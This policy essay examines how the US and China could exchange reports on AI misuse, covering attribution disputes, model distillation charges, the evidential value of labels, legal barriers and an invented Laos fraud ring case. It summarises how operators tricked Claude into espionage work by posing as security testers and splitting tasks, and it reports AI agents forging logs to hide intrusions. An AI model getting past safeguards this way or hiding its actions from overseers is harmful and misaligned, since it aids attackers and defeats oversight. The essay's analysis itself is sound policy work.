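The Nanjing company behind QScan seems to have had a similar business. The Justice Department (2026) lists the Federal Reserve, NASA and the US Senate among the victims of the hackers it employed. According to Brett Leatherman of the FBI, quoted by Greig, the company sold stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies. The FBI also said that the group had customers outside the Chinese government but did not identify them. An attack through the company's network might therefore have been a state operation or a job for another client, and investigators could not have told which from the traffic alone.

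North Korea is unusual because its state hackers steal money for the government. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by planting malicious code in wallet software that the exchange used to approve transfers. The FBI blamed North Korea. If the FBI is right, this was a state operation, even though it would look like a robbery to police. A similar state operation carried out with an AI model would not count as non-state misuse.

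A theft by North Korean hackers could lead investigators to Chinese citizens. In 2020 the United States charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million in stolen cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers. Washington could ask Beijing for help with such launderers without accusing it of the theft. Beijing would have to weigh that request against its relations with North Korea.

Some criminals in China act independently of the state. Chinese gangs cheat Chinese pensioners, and China's police arrest them by the thousand. Even i-Soon had to advertise its products and find buyers for its stolen data, which it would not have needed to do if it were simply an arm of the state. Some Americans, however, think that the distinction between state and private actors hardly exists in China. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, argues that the Communist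 Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". This is a reasonable warning about Chinese AI companies, which can't easily refuse the party, but it goes too far as a description of crime. A reader who accepted it fully would have no use for a Chinese report about private criminals.

### Accusations from both capitals

The American accusation most relevant to misuse reports came from a company. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences,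 and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that anyone can download, so the software would not have identified the group. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work.

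The choice of targets and the sorting of stolen data by intelligence value both fit espionage. But Anthropic published no evidence connecting the operators to the Chinese government. It may have had good evidence that it could not reveal. China's embassy in Washington denied Chinese involvement, and a neutral reader could not have tested either Anthropic's attribution or the denial.

More evidence doesn't necessarily change Beijing's public answer. In the QScan case, the Americans named the company, seized its internet domains and published an affidavit. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

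Lin also repeated China's charges against the US National Security Agency (NSA). In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced it had solid evidence of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Banks, power grids and communications networks depend on accurate time. Lin said the Americans had been preparing for large-scale sabotage and had never responded to the accusation. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that he also urged both countries to take the lead in following international rules in cyberspace.

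China has also accused American institutions outside the government. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents wanted for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, and alleged that the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved.

Beijing also has some reason to be suspicious of American AI companies. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency. A Chinese official might therefore regard a misuse report based on Anthropic's records as a message from American intelligence. But that would not explain why the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow every lawful government use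 of its models. Anthropic is neither a proxy nor entirely separate from the state, and much the same is true of several Chinese companies.

Volt Typhoon is the most relevant case for judging whether to believe a government that blames an intrusion on criminals. Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group that broke into the networks of power, water and communications companies in the United States. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group worked for the Chinese state and was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Two months later, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the intruders were a ransomware gang called Dark Power.

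The Chinese explanation is hard to reconcile with what the intruders did. Ransomware gangs make money by locking files or threatening to publish them, but this group stayed quiet for long periods and made no known demands. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission, though the remarks were apparently ambiguous. If they understood correctly, Beijing had publicly blamed criminals for its own operation, and the private meeting had brought the two sides closer to the truth than any public statement.

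### The copying dispute

The accusation most likely to disturb the AI talks concerns distillation, in which a company trains one model on another's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but the American developers' terms of use forbid rivals from distilling those developers' models.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that six Chinese firms made millions of requests to American models. CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies say the firms used resellers to get around bans on Chinese customers, spread their requests over many services and switched automatically when one blocked them. MiniMax, one of the six, also tried to trick Anthropic's programming agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

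The agencies added that this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". They repeated this judgment in their discussion of attribution, but did not explain its basis either time. Even if it is correct, awareness falls well short of the instructions, direction or control that Article 8 requires. The firms had an obvious commercial motive and would not have needed an order.

Beijing rejected the whole charge. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026). Khalid doubted the claim that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 fifteen days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, and Khalid quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude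 Institute as saying that this was not enough time.

That is a good argument against Fable 5 being the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out some use of Fable's answers late in training. Separate evidence of copying comes from Anthropic's September report, which named seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to ThePrint. One of the report's copying cases involved Anthropic's strongest class of models. The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models is therefore much better supported than the accusation that their government knew about it.

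The dispute could hinder misuse reports, even though copying is not what most people mean by crime. Beijing would have to ask companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot about a scammer who had used a Chinese model, and these two are unlikely to open their records to help the agencies that accused them. The advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, which is a sensible defence but gives Chinese engineers a reason to distrust anything technical an American company sends them. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Lim and Kok, thought the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings.

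So far, accusations have not stopped the police from working together. The FBI announced the QScan seizures on 26 August 2026 and joined in the copying charges on 8 September. The next day the Americans announced the Hebei drug arrests, which followed an American tip. The FBI was accusing China's security services of hacking while its agents worked with Chinese police. However, the drug case was an easier test than a hacking case would have been, because nobody suspected either government of running the drug ring.

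### What a criminal label is worth

An invented example shows when a receiver should believe the sender. Suppose American officials are looking at 100 serious intrusions from China. From experience, they think the state directed 40 of them and criminals carried out the other 60. Beijing then reports that criminals carried out one of the intrusions.

How much this should reassure the Americans depends on how Beijing uses the label. If Beijing labels half of the 60 truly criminal cases as criminal and makes no report about the rest, that gives 30 labelled cases. If it also puts the label on 20 per cent of the 40 state cases, that adds 8, for 38 in all. The chance that a labelled case is really a state operation is then 8 in 38, or 21 per cent, down from 40 per cent before the report.

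Now suppose that Beijing labels half of the state cases as criminal too. Of the 50 labelled cases, 20 are state operations, so suspicion stays at 40 per cent. The label is uninformative because Beijing applies it equally often to both kinds of case. If Beijing instead uses the label as a cover story and attaches it to 80 per cent of the state cases, 32 of the 62 labelled cases are state operations. Suspicion rises to 52 per cent, and the Americans trust Beijing less than if it had reported nothing.

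The odds that a state was responsible are multiplied by the ratio of the two labelling rates. In the favourable case that ratio is 20 to 50, so odds of 40 to 60 become 8 to 30.

The starting suspicion matters at least as much. The table uses the same labelling rates with two more invented levels of starting suspicion, one for a crime that states rarely commit and one for a typical target of spies and soldiers.

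| Suspicion before the report | Label on 20% of state cases | Label on 50% of state cases | Label on 80% of state cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, such as a dating scam | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 40%, such as a break-in at a large company | 21% | 40% | 52% |
| 90%, such as a silent intrusion into a power grid | 78% | 90% | 94% |

The Americans would reasonably treat a dating scam as crime even if they thought Beijing habitually lied. In a power grid case, they would suspect the Chinese state even if Beijing was usually honest. The sender's word matters most in the middle row, which covers hired hackers and thefts of company data. This helps explain why drug and fraud cases have gone better than hacking cases.

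The example assumes known labelling rates, but a real receiver would have to estimate them from cases in which the truth came out later. Volt Typhoon would make the American estimate for Beijing less favourable. Accurate reports about fraud might improve it a little, but a government can tell the truth about scammers it has no reason to protect and still lie about its own contractors.

### Arrests, data and awkward admissions

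A label is more credible when the sender backs it with something that would be hard to supply if the label were false. Suppose, in the middle row, that Beijing could offer an arrest and matching evidence in 15 of the 60 criminal cases but could stage them convincingly in only 2 of the 40 state cases. A report with both would then have a 2 in 17 chance, or about 12 per cent, of concerning a state case.

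An arrest meets this standard only if the other side can examine the evidence. The United States could not do so for the men China blamed for stealing American personnel records. A government could stage a convincing arrest, but it would have to jail an innocent person or sacrifice a useful hacker, and it would risk the suspect later talking.

Data can be easier and faster to check. If Chinese police sent a copy of the malicious program, the victim could compare it with the one on its own network. If they sent the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, the FBI could see whether the ransom had gone there. A match would show that the sender had found the right intruder, but it would not prove that the intruder had no sponsor. A record of how the hackers split the ransom would be better evidence that they had no sponsor, because spies seldom need such a record.

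Reports that embarrass the sender would be the most persuasive. If Beijing reported that employees of a government contractor had stolen from an American company in their spare time, it would be admitting that it used such contractors, and Washington would probably believe the report for that reason. Washington could similarly report that an American had attacked a Chinese hospital, or that an American cloud company had ignored warnings about a customer. Neither government has much practice at making such admissions, and neither would want to start with a serious case.

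### Attacks disguised as the rival's

Suspicion can also be a reason to have a channel. In the essay that started the Brookings debate on non-state misuse, Chan imagined an attacker that strikes one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. He thought a direct line would let the two governments clarify the source before the crisis grew, instead of leaving the country under attack to rely on its own guesses.

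Attackers have disguised themselves this way before, and the best-documented cases were the work of states. In April 2015 hackers who called themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamist messages. Investigators later blamed a Russian military group. Russian officers also disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program they had built to resemble North Korean work. A criminal or terrorist group could probably attempt something similar by using AI models to write code and messages in another group's style.

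Distrust makes such tricks more effective. Dong Ting, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, observed that when trust is low, anything unclear "gets sorted into the worst-case interpretation by default". Dong would model a remedy on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, the Americans had taken almost twelve hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

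The hotline was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, which included a case much like the one that worries Chan. Unknown forces, which turned out to be Israeli, attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The Soviets could check this by watching the planes.

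A denial alone would achieve less. If American officials asked China whether it had attacked a power company, China would say no even if it had. The two rates in the example above would then be equal, so the answer would give the officials no evidence either way.

An innocent government may have evidence the victim needs. Suppose a terrorist group attacked an American power company through a rented server in Shenzhen. American records would trace the attack only as far as that server. Chinese police could seize it and find out who had logged in, from which country and when. If the times and the volume of data matched the American records, Washington would have a reason to look beyond China. Beijing could forge the server's logs, but the forgery would have to match the records of the next network in the chain, which might be in a country the Americans trust.

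In an essay on military AI in the same volume, Qi Haotian argued that the two sides should use a channel to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, and "not to settle blame in real time". This narrow use also suits criminal attacks, because engineers can often tell within hours that an attack passed through a hijacked machine, while finding out who paid the attacker may take years. The FBI had been investigating the network behind QScan since 2018 when it seized the domains.

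## What could a misuse report contain, and what would have to stay out?

If Chinese police seized a hijacked server in Shenzhen, they would have to decide which of its records to send to Washington. Neither government has published a form for such a report, but Kyle Chan and Qi Haotian, two members of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, have each listed what a report might contain. Chan's list is for crimes and attacks that involve AI, and Qi's is for emergencies that involve military AI. The sender would give up little by sharing most of the items. Prompts, suspects' names and judgments about who was responsible are harder to share, and laws in both countries restrict what companies can hand over.

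### Two lists

Chan suggested that the two countries tell each other what kind of activity took place, what the offender was probably trying to achieve and which people or groups might be involved. He also suggested sharing patterns of behaviour and examples of prompts and outputs. He hoped comparing cases would reveal cross-border patterns that neither country could easily detect alone.

In the June 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues, Qi offered a "minimal template for what can be exchanged quickly", with five items: the time window, the affected sector, preliminary confidence in attribution, signs that someone has disguised the source, and the steps taken to contain the spread. Qi wrote it for military anomalies, when two governments may have very little time to avoid a clash. It would also work for a criminal attack on a bank or a power grid, because the other side would want the same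 facts early. It is less suited to fraud, since police can't find a scammer with only a sector and a time window.

Both lists leave out things that police would need. They do not include the fake websites and attackers' internet addresses that made up much of the two countries' cybercrime exchange after 2015. They also omit victims, although Chinese police may want to know first whether any are Chinese. Neither list has a place for a request, so the receiver might not know whether the sender wanted an arrest, a piece of information or nothing. The Guantánamo cases also showed that each item needs a note on where it came from.

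### What each item would cost the sender

The table combines the two lists with the missing items and sorts them roughly by cost.

| Item | Whose list | How the sender would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime and likely aim | Chan | Send as it is |
| Time window and affected sector | Qi | Send as it is |
| Steps taken to contain the spread | Qi | Send as it is, unless they reveal a defence |
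| Fake websites, cryptocurrency wallets, malicious files | Neither | Send as they are, or as codes that identify a file |
| Sample prompts and outputs | Chan | Paraphrase, and remove names and dangerous details |
| Patterns of behaviour | Chan | Leave out those that show how the sender detected the offender |
| Confidence in attribution and signs of disguise | Qi | Leave out whatever rests on secret sources |
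| Suspects | Chan | Name them only with evidence of a crime in both countries |
| Working methods of getting past safeguards | Neither | Withhold |
| Intelligence sources | Neither | Withhold |
| Identities of other users | Neither | Withhold |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Neither | Withhold |

The items that are easiest to share are mostly things the offender made or did in public. Anyone with the address can visit a fake trading site, and anyone can follow payments to a bitcoin wallet. Police can identify a malicious program by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of the file. The receiver can then search for the same file without getting a working copy from the sender.

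Prompts need more editing. A scammer's request for a tender message to a widower in Ohio reveals almost nothing about the model, so a company could share it after removing the widower's name. But a hacker's prompt may contain the trick that got past the model's restrictions, and a question about a virus may be dangerous in itself. The company could describe such a request in a sentence and withhold the wording. Police would lose little, but an engineer trying to block the same trick in another model would lose most of what made the report useful.

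Reporting some patterns of behaviour would reveal how the sender caught the offender. If a company wrote that it had found a ring because 38 accounts shared one payment card, the next ring would use more cards. A ring's working hours or its standard opening line to victims would be safer to report.

The confidence stated in a report can hint at evidence the sender has withheld. If American officials told Beijing that they were highly confident a certain gang was responsible, but attached evidence that supported only a guess, Chinese analysts would suspect that the Americans had an informant or an intercepted message. To avoid this, the sender could state only the confidence that the attached evidence justifies, though it would then sound less sure than it is.

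Attackers can also falsify evidence. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by forging logs, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A useful misuse report would therefore distinguish records that the offender could have altered from those held by a bank, a telephone company or another victim.

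Reports that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Chinese analysts could use a hundred American reports to work out which languages and tricks American companies detect well, and perhaps which they miss. Washington could limit this risk by sending only cases that involve a Chinese suspect, victim or company, which are the cases Beijing could act on anyway.

The last four items in the table would stay out of almost any report. A method that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a rival's models, so withholding it could leave those models exposed, but sharing it would give the rival a way around the first company's safeguards. The names of other users would stay out because criminals often use stolen accounts, and because a government might use a fraud inquiry to find a critic.

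### Tips and evidence

What a report should contain depends largely on whether the receiver wants to find a criminal or convict one. A tip only has to be good enough for police to start investigating, but a court usually needs records that someone can vouch for. The two countries can request such records from each other through a formal procedure called *mutual legal assistance*. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2000) contains the rules.

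Requests under the agreement pass between the US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice. The sender must name the investigating agency, summarise the facts, list the offences and possible punishments, say what evidence it wants and why, and set a deadline. In an urgent case the receiver may accept a less formal request, which the sender normally confirms in writing within fifteen days. The two sides may also agree to help with a category of offences even if the conduct isn't a crime in both countries. They could use that provision for a new kind of AI crime that only one of them had outlawed.

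The agreement protects secrecy fairly well on paper. The receiver must keep a request confidential if the sender asks, or warn that it can't. The country that obtains evidence may use it only for the case it described, unless the other country agrees to other uses. But the agreement makes an exception for a prosecutor's constitutional duties. American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that could help clear them, so Beijing could not be sure its information would stay secret once an American trial began.

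The police do not have to use the formal procedure to share a tip. Article 21 allows the two countries to help each other through any other arrangement or practice, so American and Chinese officers could exchange a misuse report first, and lawyers could collect the evidence later.

It is less clear how well the formal procedure works now. Since Beijing suspended legal assistance in August 2022, the two governments have publicised many joint police cases but have said much less about requests for evidence. The two countries have also had a Joint Liaison Group on Law Enforcement Cooperation since the late 1990s, in which officials could take up difficult cases.

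### What Chinese law allows

Since October 2018, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) has forbidden any person or organisation in China to give a foreign state evidence or other assistance in a criminal case without the Chinese authorities' approval.

The law also lets officials refuse a request if Chinese authorities are already investigating or prosecuting the same crime. Under the 2000 agreement, an open investigation justifies only a delay or extra conditions, and officials can refuse on this ground only after a final judgment. Fraud rings often have victims in both countries, so Chinese police might well have a case of their own. That wouldn't oblige them to refuse, and in the Hebei drug case they merged the American tip with their own inquiry.

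The Ministry of State Security is one of the bodies that may carry out requests under the 2018 law. This is unlikely to matter for a request about a dating scam, but a request about hired hackers could reach the ministry that the Americans suspect of employing them.

A second restriction comes from Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. Under the English text at the Cyber Policy Portal, "competent authorities" handle foreign police requests for data, and companies may not hand over data stored in China without approval. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, explained that an earlier draft covered only data that foreign authorities had requested, but the final version also covers data that a company volunteers. So DeepSeek could not lawfully email the FBI a list of scammers' accounts on its own initiative. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $740,000),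 according to Clifford Chance's *PRC data security law a new milestone in data legislation* (2021).

The restriction still applies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Article 36 as a blocking statute, meaning a law that stops companies from answering foreign authorities directly.

These laws do not prevent the Chinese government from sending a report. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for an investigation. Chinese police could therefore collect a scammer's prompts from a Chinese AI company and decide how much to pass on. How much an American investigator saw would depend mainly on whether Chinese officials wanted to help.

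### What American law allows

American companies have more freedom to decide, but the rules are confusing. The main one is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily disclosing their contents. The law predates today's chatbots, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it covers prompts, but a cautious company would probably assume it does.

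The act has exceptions. A company may disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which could cover some reports about people who abuse its service. It may also disclose them to an American agency in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. That exception doesn't extend to foreign governments, so a company that found evidence of a planned attack on a Chinese hospital in a user's prompts would normally have to give the prompts to American officials and rely on those officials to warn Beijing.

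Account records, such as payment details and login times, follow different rules. The act restricts what a company may volunteer to American authorities but does little to stop it from giving the same records to anyone else. Under this law alone, an American company could send a scammer's billing details to the Chinese police more easily than to the FBI, though its privacy policy and lawyers would probably prevent that.

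Chinese police who want the conversations themselves have to ask the Justice Department, which must get a warrant from an American judge. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators approach American companies directly, but China has no such agreement. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests for records held in the United States took about ten months on average.

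A different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers technical warnings. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or with the American government, as long as they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The act excludes foreign governments and bodies they control, so a message to the Ministry of Public Security would have no protection. A message to a private Chinese AI company might lead to a dispute over who controls that company. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November only for a short period, so a company would have to check that it was in force before relying on it.

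The FBI can share with foreign police a good deal of the information it has lawfully obtained. Grand jury material usually needs a judge's permission, and classified material needs approval from the agency that produced it. The easiest reports for the United States to send would therefore draw on victims' complaints, public records and information that companies had volunteered.

### Six ways to send a report

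| Route | Urgency | Evidence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Possibly hours, if someone answers | Early facts and tips | Governments only, with no published rules on use |
| Police to police | Usually weeks or months | Tips, and samples for comparison | Depends on the officers who receive the report |
| Company to company | Possibly hours | Technical details, of little use in court | Companies can agree on limits, but their governments may obtain the data |
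| Interpol | Hours to send, longer to get action | Tips, wanted notices and descriptions of methods | The sender can limit which countries see a message |
| UN cybercrime convention | Not yet available | Formal requests for electronic evidence | Would depend partly on each country's law |
| 2000 legal assistance agreement | Often months, with a faster urgent form | Records that a court can use | Written limits on disclosure and use |

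The AI incident channel should be the best route for an attack that is still under way. It would be a poor place for most fraud cases, which do not threaten national security. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented the American proposal as a way to communicate, not a treaty. If so, neither side would be obliged to reply. Officials could still use the channel to say that a report was on its way to the police and deserved attention.

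Police contacts suit fraud better because police can question suspects in person, but suspects with friends in the force could learn of the report. Computer security teams already use a set of markings called the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees a warning. For example, "red" restricts it to the people who received it, and "green" allows them to share it with others in their field. The two police forces could adopt these markings immediately, though neither could force the other to follow them.

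Interpol connects the police of both countries through a secure network. Its purple notices describe criminals' methods, devices and hiding places, so they would suit a warning about a new AI scam. They could also reach the countries where the scammers work. But Interpol can't make any police force act, and a government may not want dozens of other governments to read about a weakness in one of its companies' models.

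The UN Convention against Cybercrime could provide a common legal basis, but not soon. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it and three have ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States has not signed. Unless that changes, the convention would not oblige American officials to answer a Chinese request even if it took effect.

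The UN Cybercrime Convention would not need new language to cover fraud with AI, because it applies regardless of the technology an offender uses (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Some governments want to extend it anyway, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, which the United States would find hard to accept.

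China also proposed that companies providing advertising, payment or technical support could be held liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Anjum and Abdalla do not say whether this would reach AI companies. If it did, companies, like governments, might prefer not to receive misuse reports. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint in adding offenses.

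### Exchanges between companies

The companies could in principle share information without involving either government. Before the September talks, an anonymous source told Reuters that the United States had suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. The Jerusalem Post quotes a White House official denying that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September, so the idea may have been tentative. In his November remarks, as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent did not mention any such exchange.

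Direct sharing between companies is attractive because an AI company can close an account within minutes and its engineers understand another company's description of a trick at once. American developers already have a body for this kind of work, the Frontier Model Forum, which four American companies founded in 2023. Qi also wants to involve companies and researchers directly.

But the same source told Reuters that Washington also wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models. Washington would then be asking American companies to trust the firms it accused of stealing from them. Chinese rules could also discourage sharing. According to Clifford Chance, rules from 2021 require the provider of a network product to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it. It is unclear whether a way of tricking a chatbot would count as such a flaw. But an American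 company that privately told a Chinese developer about a weakness in the developer's software should expect the Chinese government to learn of it within days.

Companies could start with something narrower, such as checking whether they have banned the same people. But doing this by exchanging hashes of phone numbers, rather than the numbers themselves, would not protect anyone's privacy. Chinese mobile numbers have 11 digits and begin with 1, so there are at most 10 billion of them, and a modern graphics card could hash every one in seconds and find the matches.

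*Private set intersection* is a better method. In one version, each company turns every phone number x on its list into another number, H(x), and raises that to a secret power, a for the first company and b for the second. The arithmetic used makes the power very hard to work out from the result. The companies swap lists, and each applies its own power to the entries it receives. A phone number on both lists gives the same result, because (H(x)^a)^b equals (H(x)^b)^a. The other entries remain unreadable.

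A dishonest participant can still misuse the method, even though the mathematics is sound. A company could put a dissident's phone number on its list and learn from a match that the other company had banned that person. Limits on the length and frequency of the lists would slow such searches but not stop them. The companies could also require evidence of fraud for a matched entry, such as a victim's complaint, before either revealed anything more.

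### An invented fraud ring

The following case is imaginary, but its parts resemble real ones. A fraud ring of 60 people works from a rented office block in Laos. Workers on one floor persuade Americans to invest in fake cryptocurrency, using messages written by an American company's hosted chatbot. Workers on the other floor do the same to Chinese pensioners, using a Chinese open-weight model that the ring runs on its own computers, where no provider can see how it is used. Both groups send their victims to the same fake trading sites.

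The American company notices first, when its software flags an account that has asked for hundreds of affectionate messages to different people. Staff link 37 more accounts to it. The conversations contain the addresses of three trading sites and two cryptocurrency wallets. One of the ring's workers has pasted in Chinese text that another model wrote and asked for an English version, so the staff suspect a second group of victims. The company might instead have mistaken the messages for ordinary romance, or closed the accounts and told nobody, in which case the ring would have been back under new names the next day.

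On day 6 the company sends the FBI the sites, the wallets and a short description, relying on its right to protect its service. The FBI gets a warrant for the full conversations. It then searches the complaints it has received and finds 42 Americans who lost $4.2 million to these sites over 60 days, or $70,000 a day. Without those complaints, the FBI would have had suspicious accounts but no proven victim, and the case might have stopped.

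The FBI's draft for the Chinese police is shorter than the file it is based on. The table shows how the report changes as it is passed on.

| Item | Company to FBI, day 6 | FBI to Chinese police, day 15 | Chinese reply, day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Suspected investment fraud | Investment fraud with 42 American victims | The same ring cheated 310 people in China |
| Sites and wallets | Three sites, two wallets | The same | Five more sites, one more wallet |
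| Prompts | Short description, full text after a warrant | Two paraphrased examples and a common opening line | Request for the full text |
| Models | Its own, and probably one other | An American model, with the other unnamed | No comment |
| People | 38 account names, mostly false | One manager's nickname and city | Two managers' real names |
| Confidence | Moderate that one group ran the accounts | High that this is private fraud | Agrees |
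| Request | None | Look for Chinese victims, identify the manager, delay any arrests | A joint approach to the police in Laos |

The FBI leaves out the name of the Chinese model, although the company's staff have a good idea which one it is. The name would not help anyone find the ring, and Beijing might see it as a reason to ban the product. The bureau also leaves out the 38 accounts, because some may belong to people whose passwords the ring stole.

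The FBI sends the report through the police working group, since a fraud of this size is not a national security event. Politics could stop the exchange at this point, as it did in August 2022. A corrupt officer could also warn the ring. The FBI has tried to limit that danger by naming the manager's city but not the building. However, it has had to include the websites, which a careful ring would abandon as soon as it was warned.

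The Chinese police can check the American report against their own records. They search their complaints for the three sites and find 310 victims who have lost 27 million yuan, about $4 million. They trace the second wallet to a money dealer in Guangdong, who knows the managers' real names. If the ring had cheated only Americans, the search of complaints would have found nothing, and the police might have put cases with Chinese victims first.

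Silence would have been the worst result for the Americans, because they would not have known whether the police were working on the case, uninterested or compromised. A brief acknowledgement within two or three days, even without findings, would have helped the FBI decide whether to approach Laos alone.

The two countries then have to coordinate their timing. If Laos carries out a raid at China's request while the FBI is still tracing money, the ring's American helpers will have time to empty their accounts. In this version, China and the United States agree on a date, and police in Laos arrest 51 people on day 40. Most are Chinese citizens, and Laos sends them to China along with the computers.

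Now both sides need evidence, and the process slows down. Chinese prosecutors want the conversations from the American company, so they make a formal request under the 2000 agreement. American prosecutors want copies of the seized computers to build a case against a money launderer in California. China may refuse because it is already prosecuting the ring, or it may agree on condition that the Americans keep the material secret. The Americans can't fully promise that once the launderer goes on trial.

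The FBI began with a tip. A formal request might have taken ten months to answer, the time the 2013 review found typical for requests to the United States. If the ring had continued at the same rate for those 300 days, Americans would have lost another $21 million.

The seized computers also hold the only good record of how the ring used the open-weight model. Chinese technicians might find that someone had retrained it on thousands of successful scam conversations. The model's developer and the American company would both want to know that, because a ring that has made one such model will probably sell copies. Article 36 would not stop the Chinese police from telling them. But the police would have closed their case by then, and nobody in Washington would know to ask about the model.
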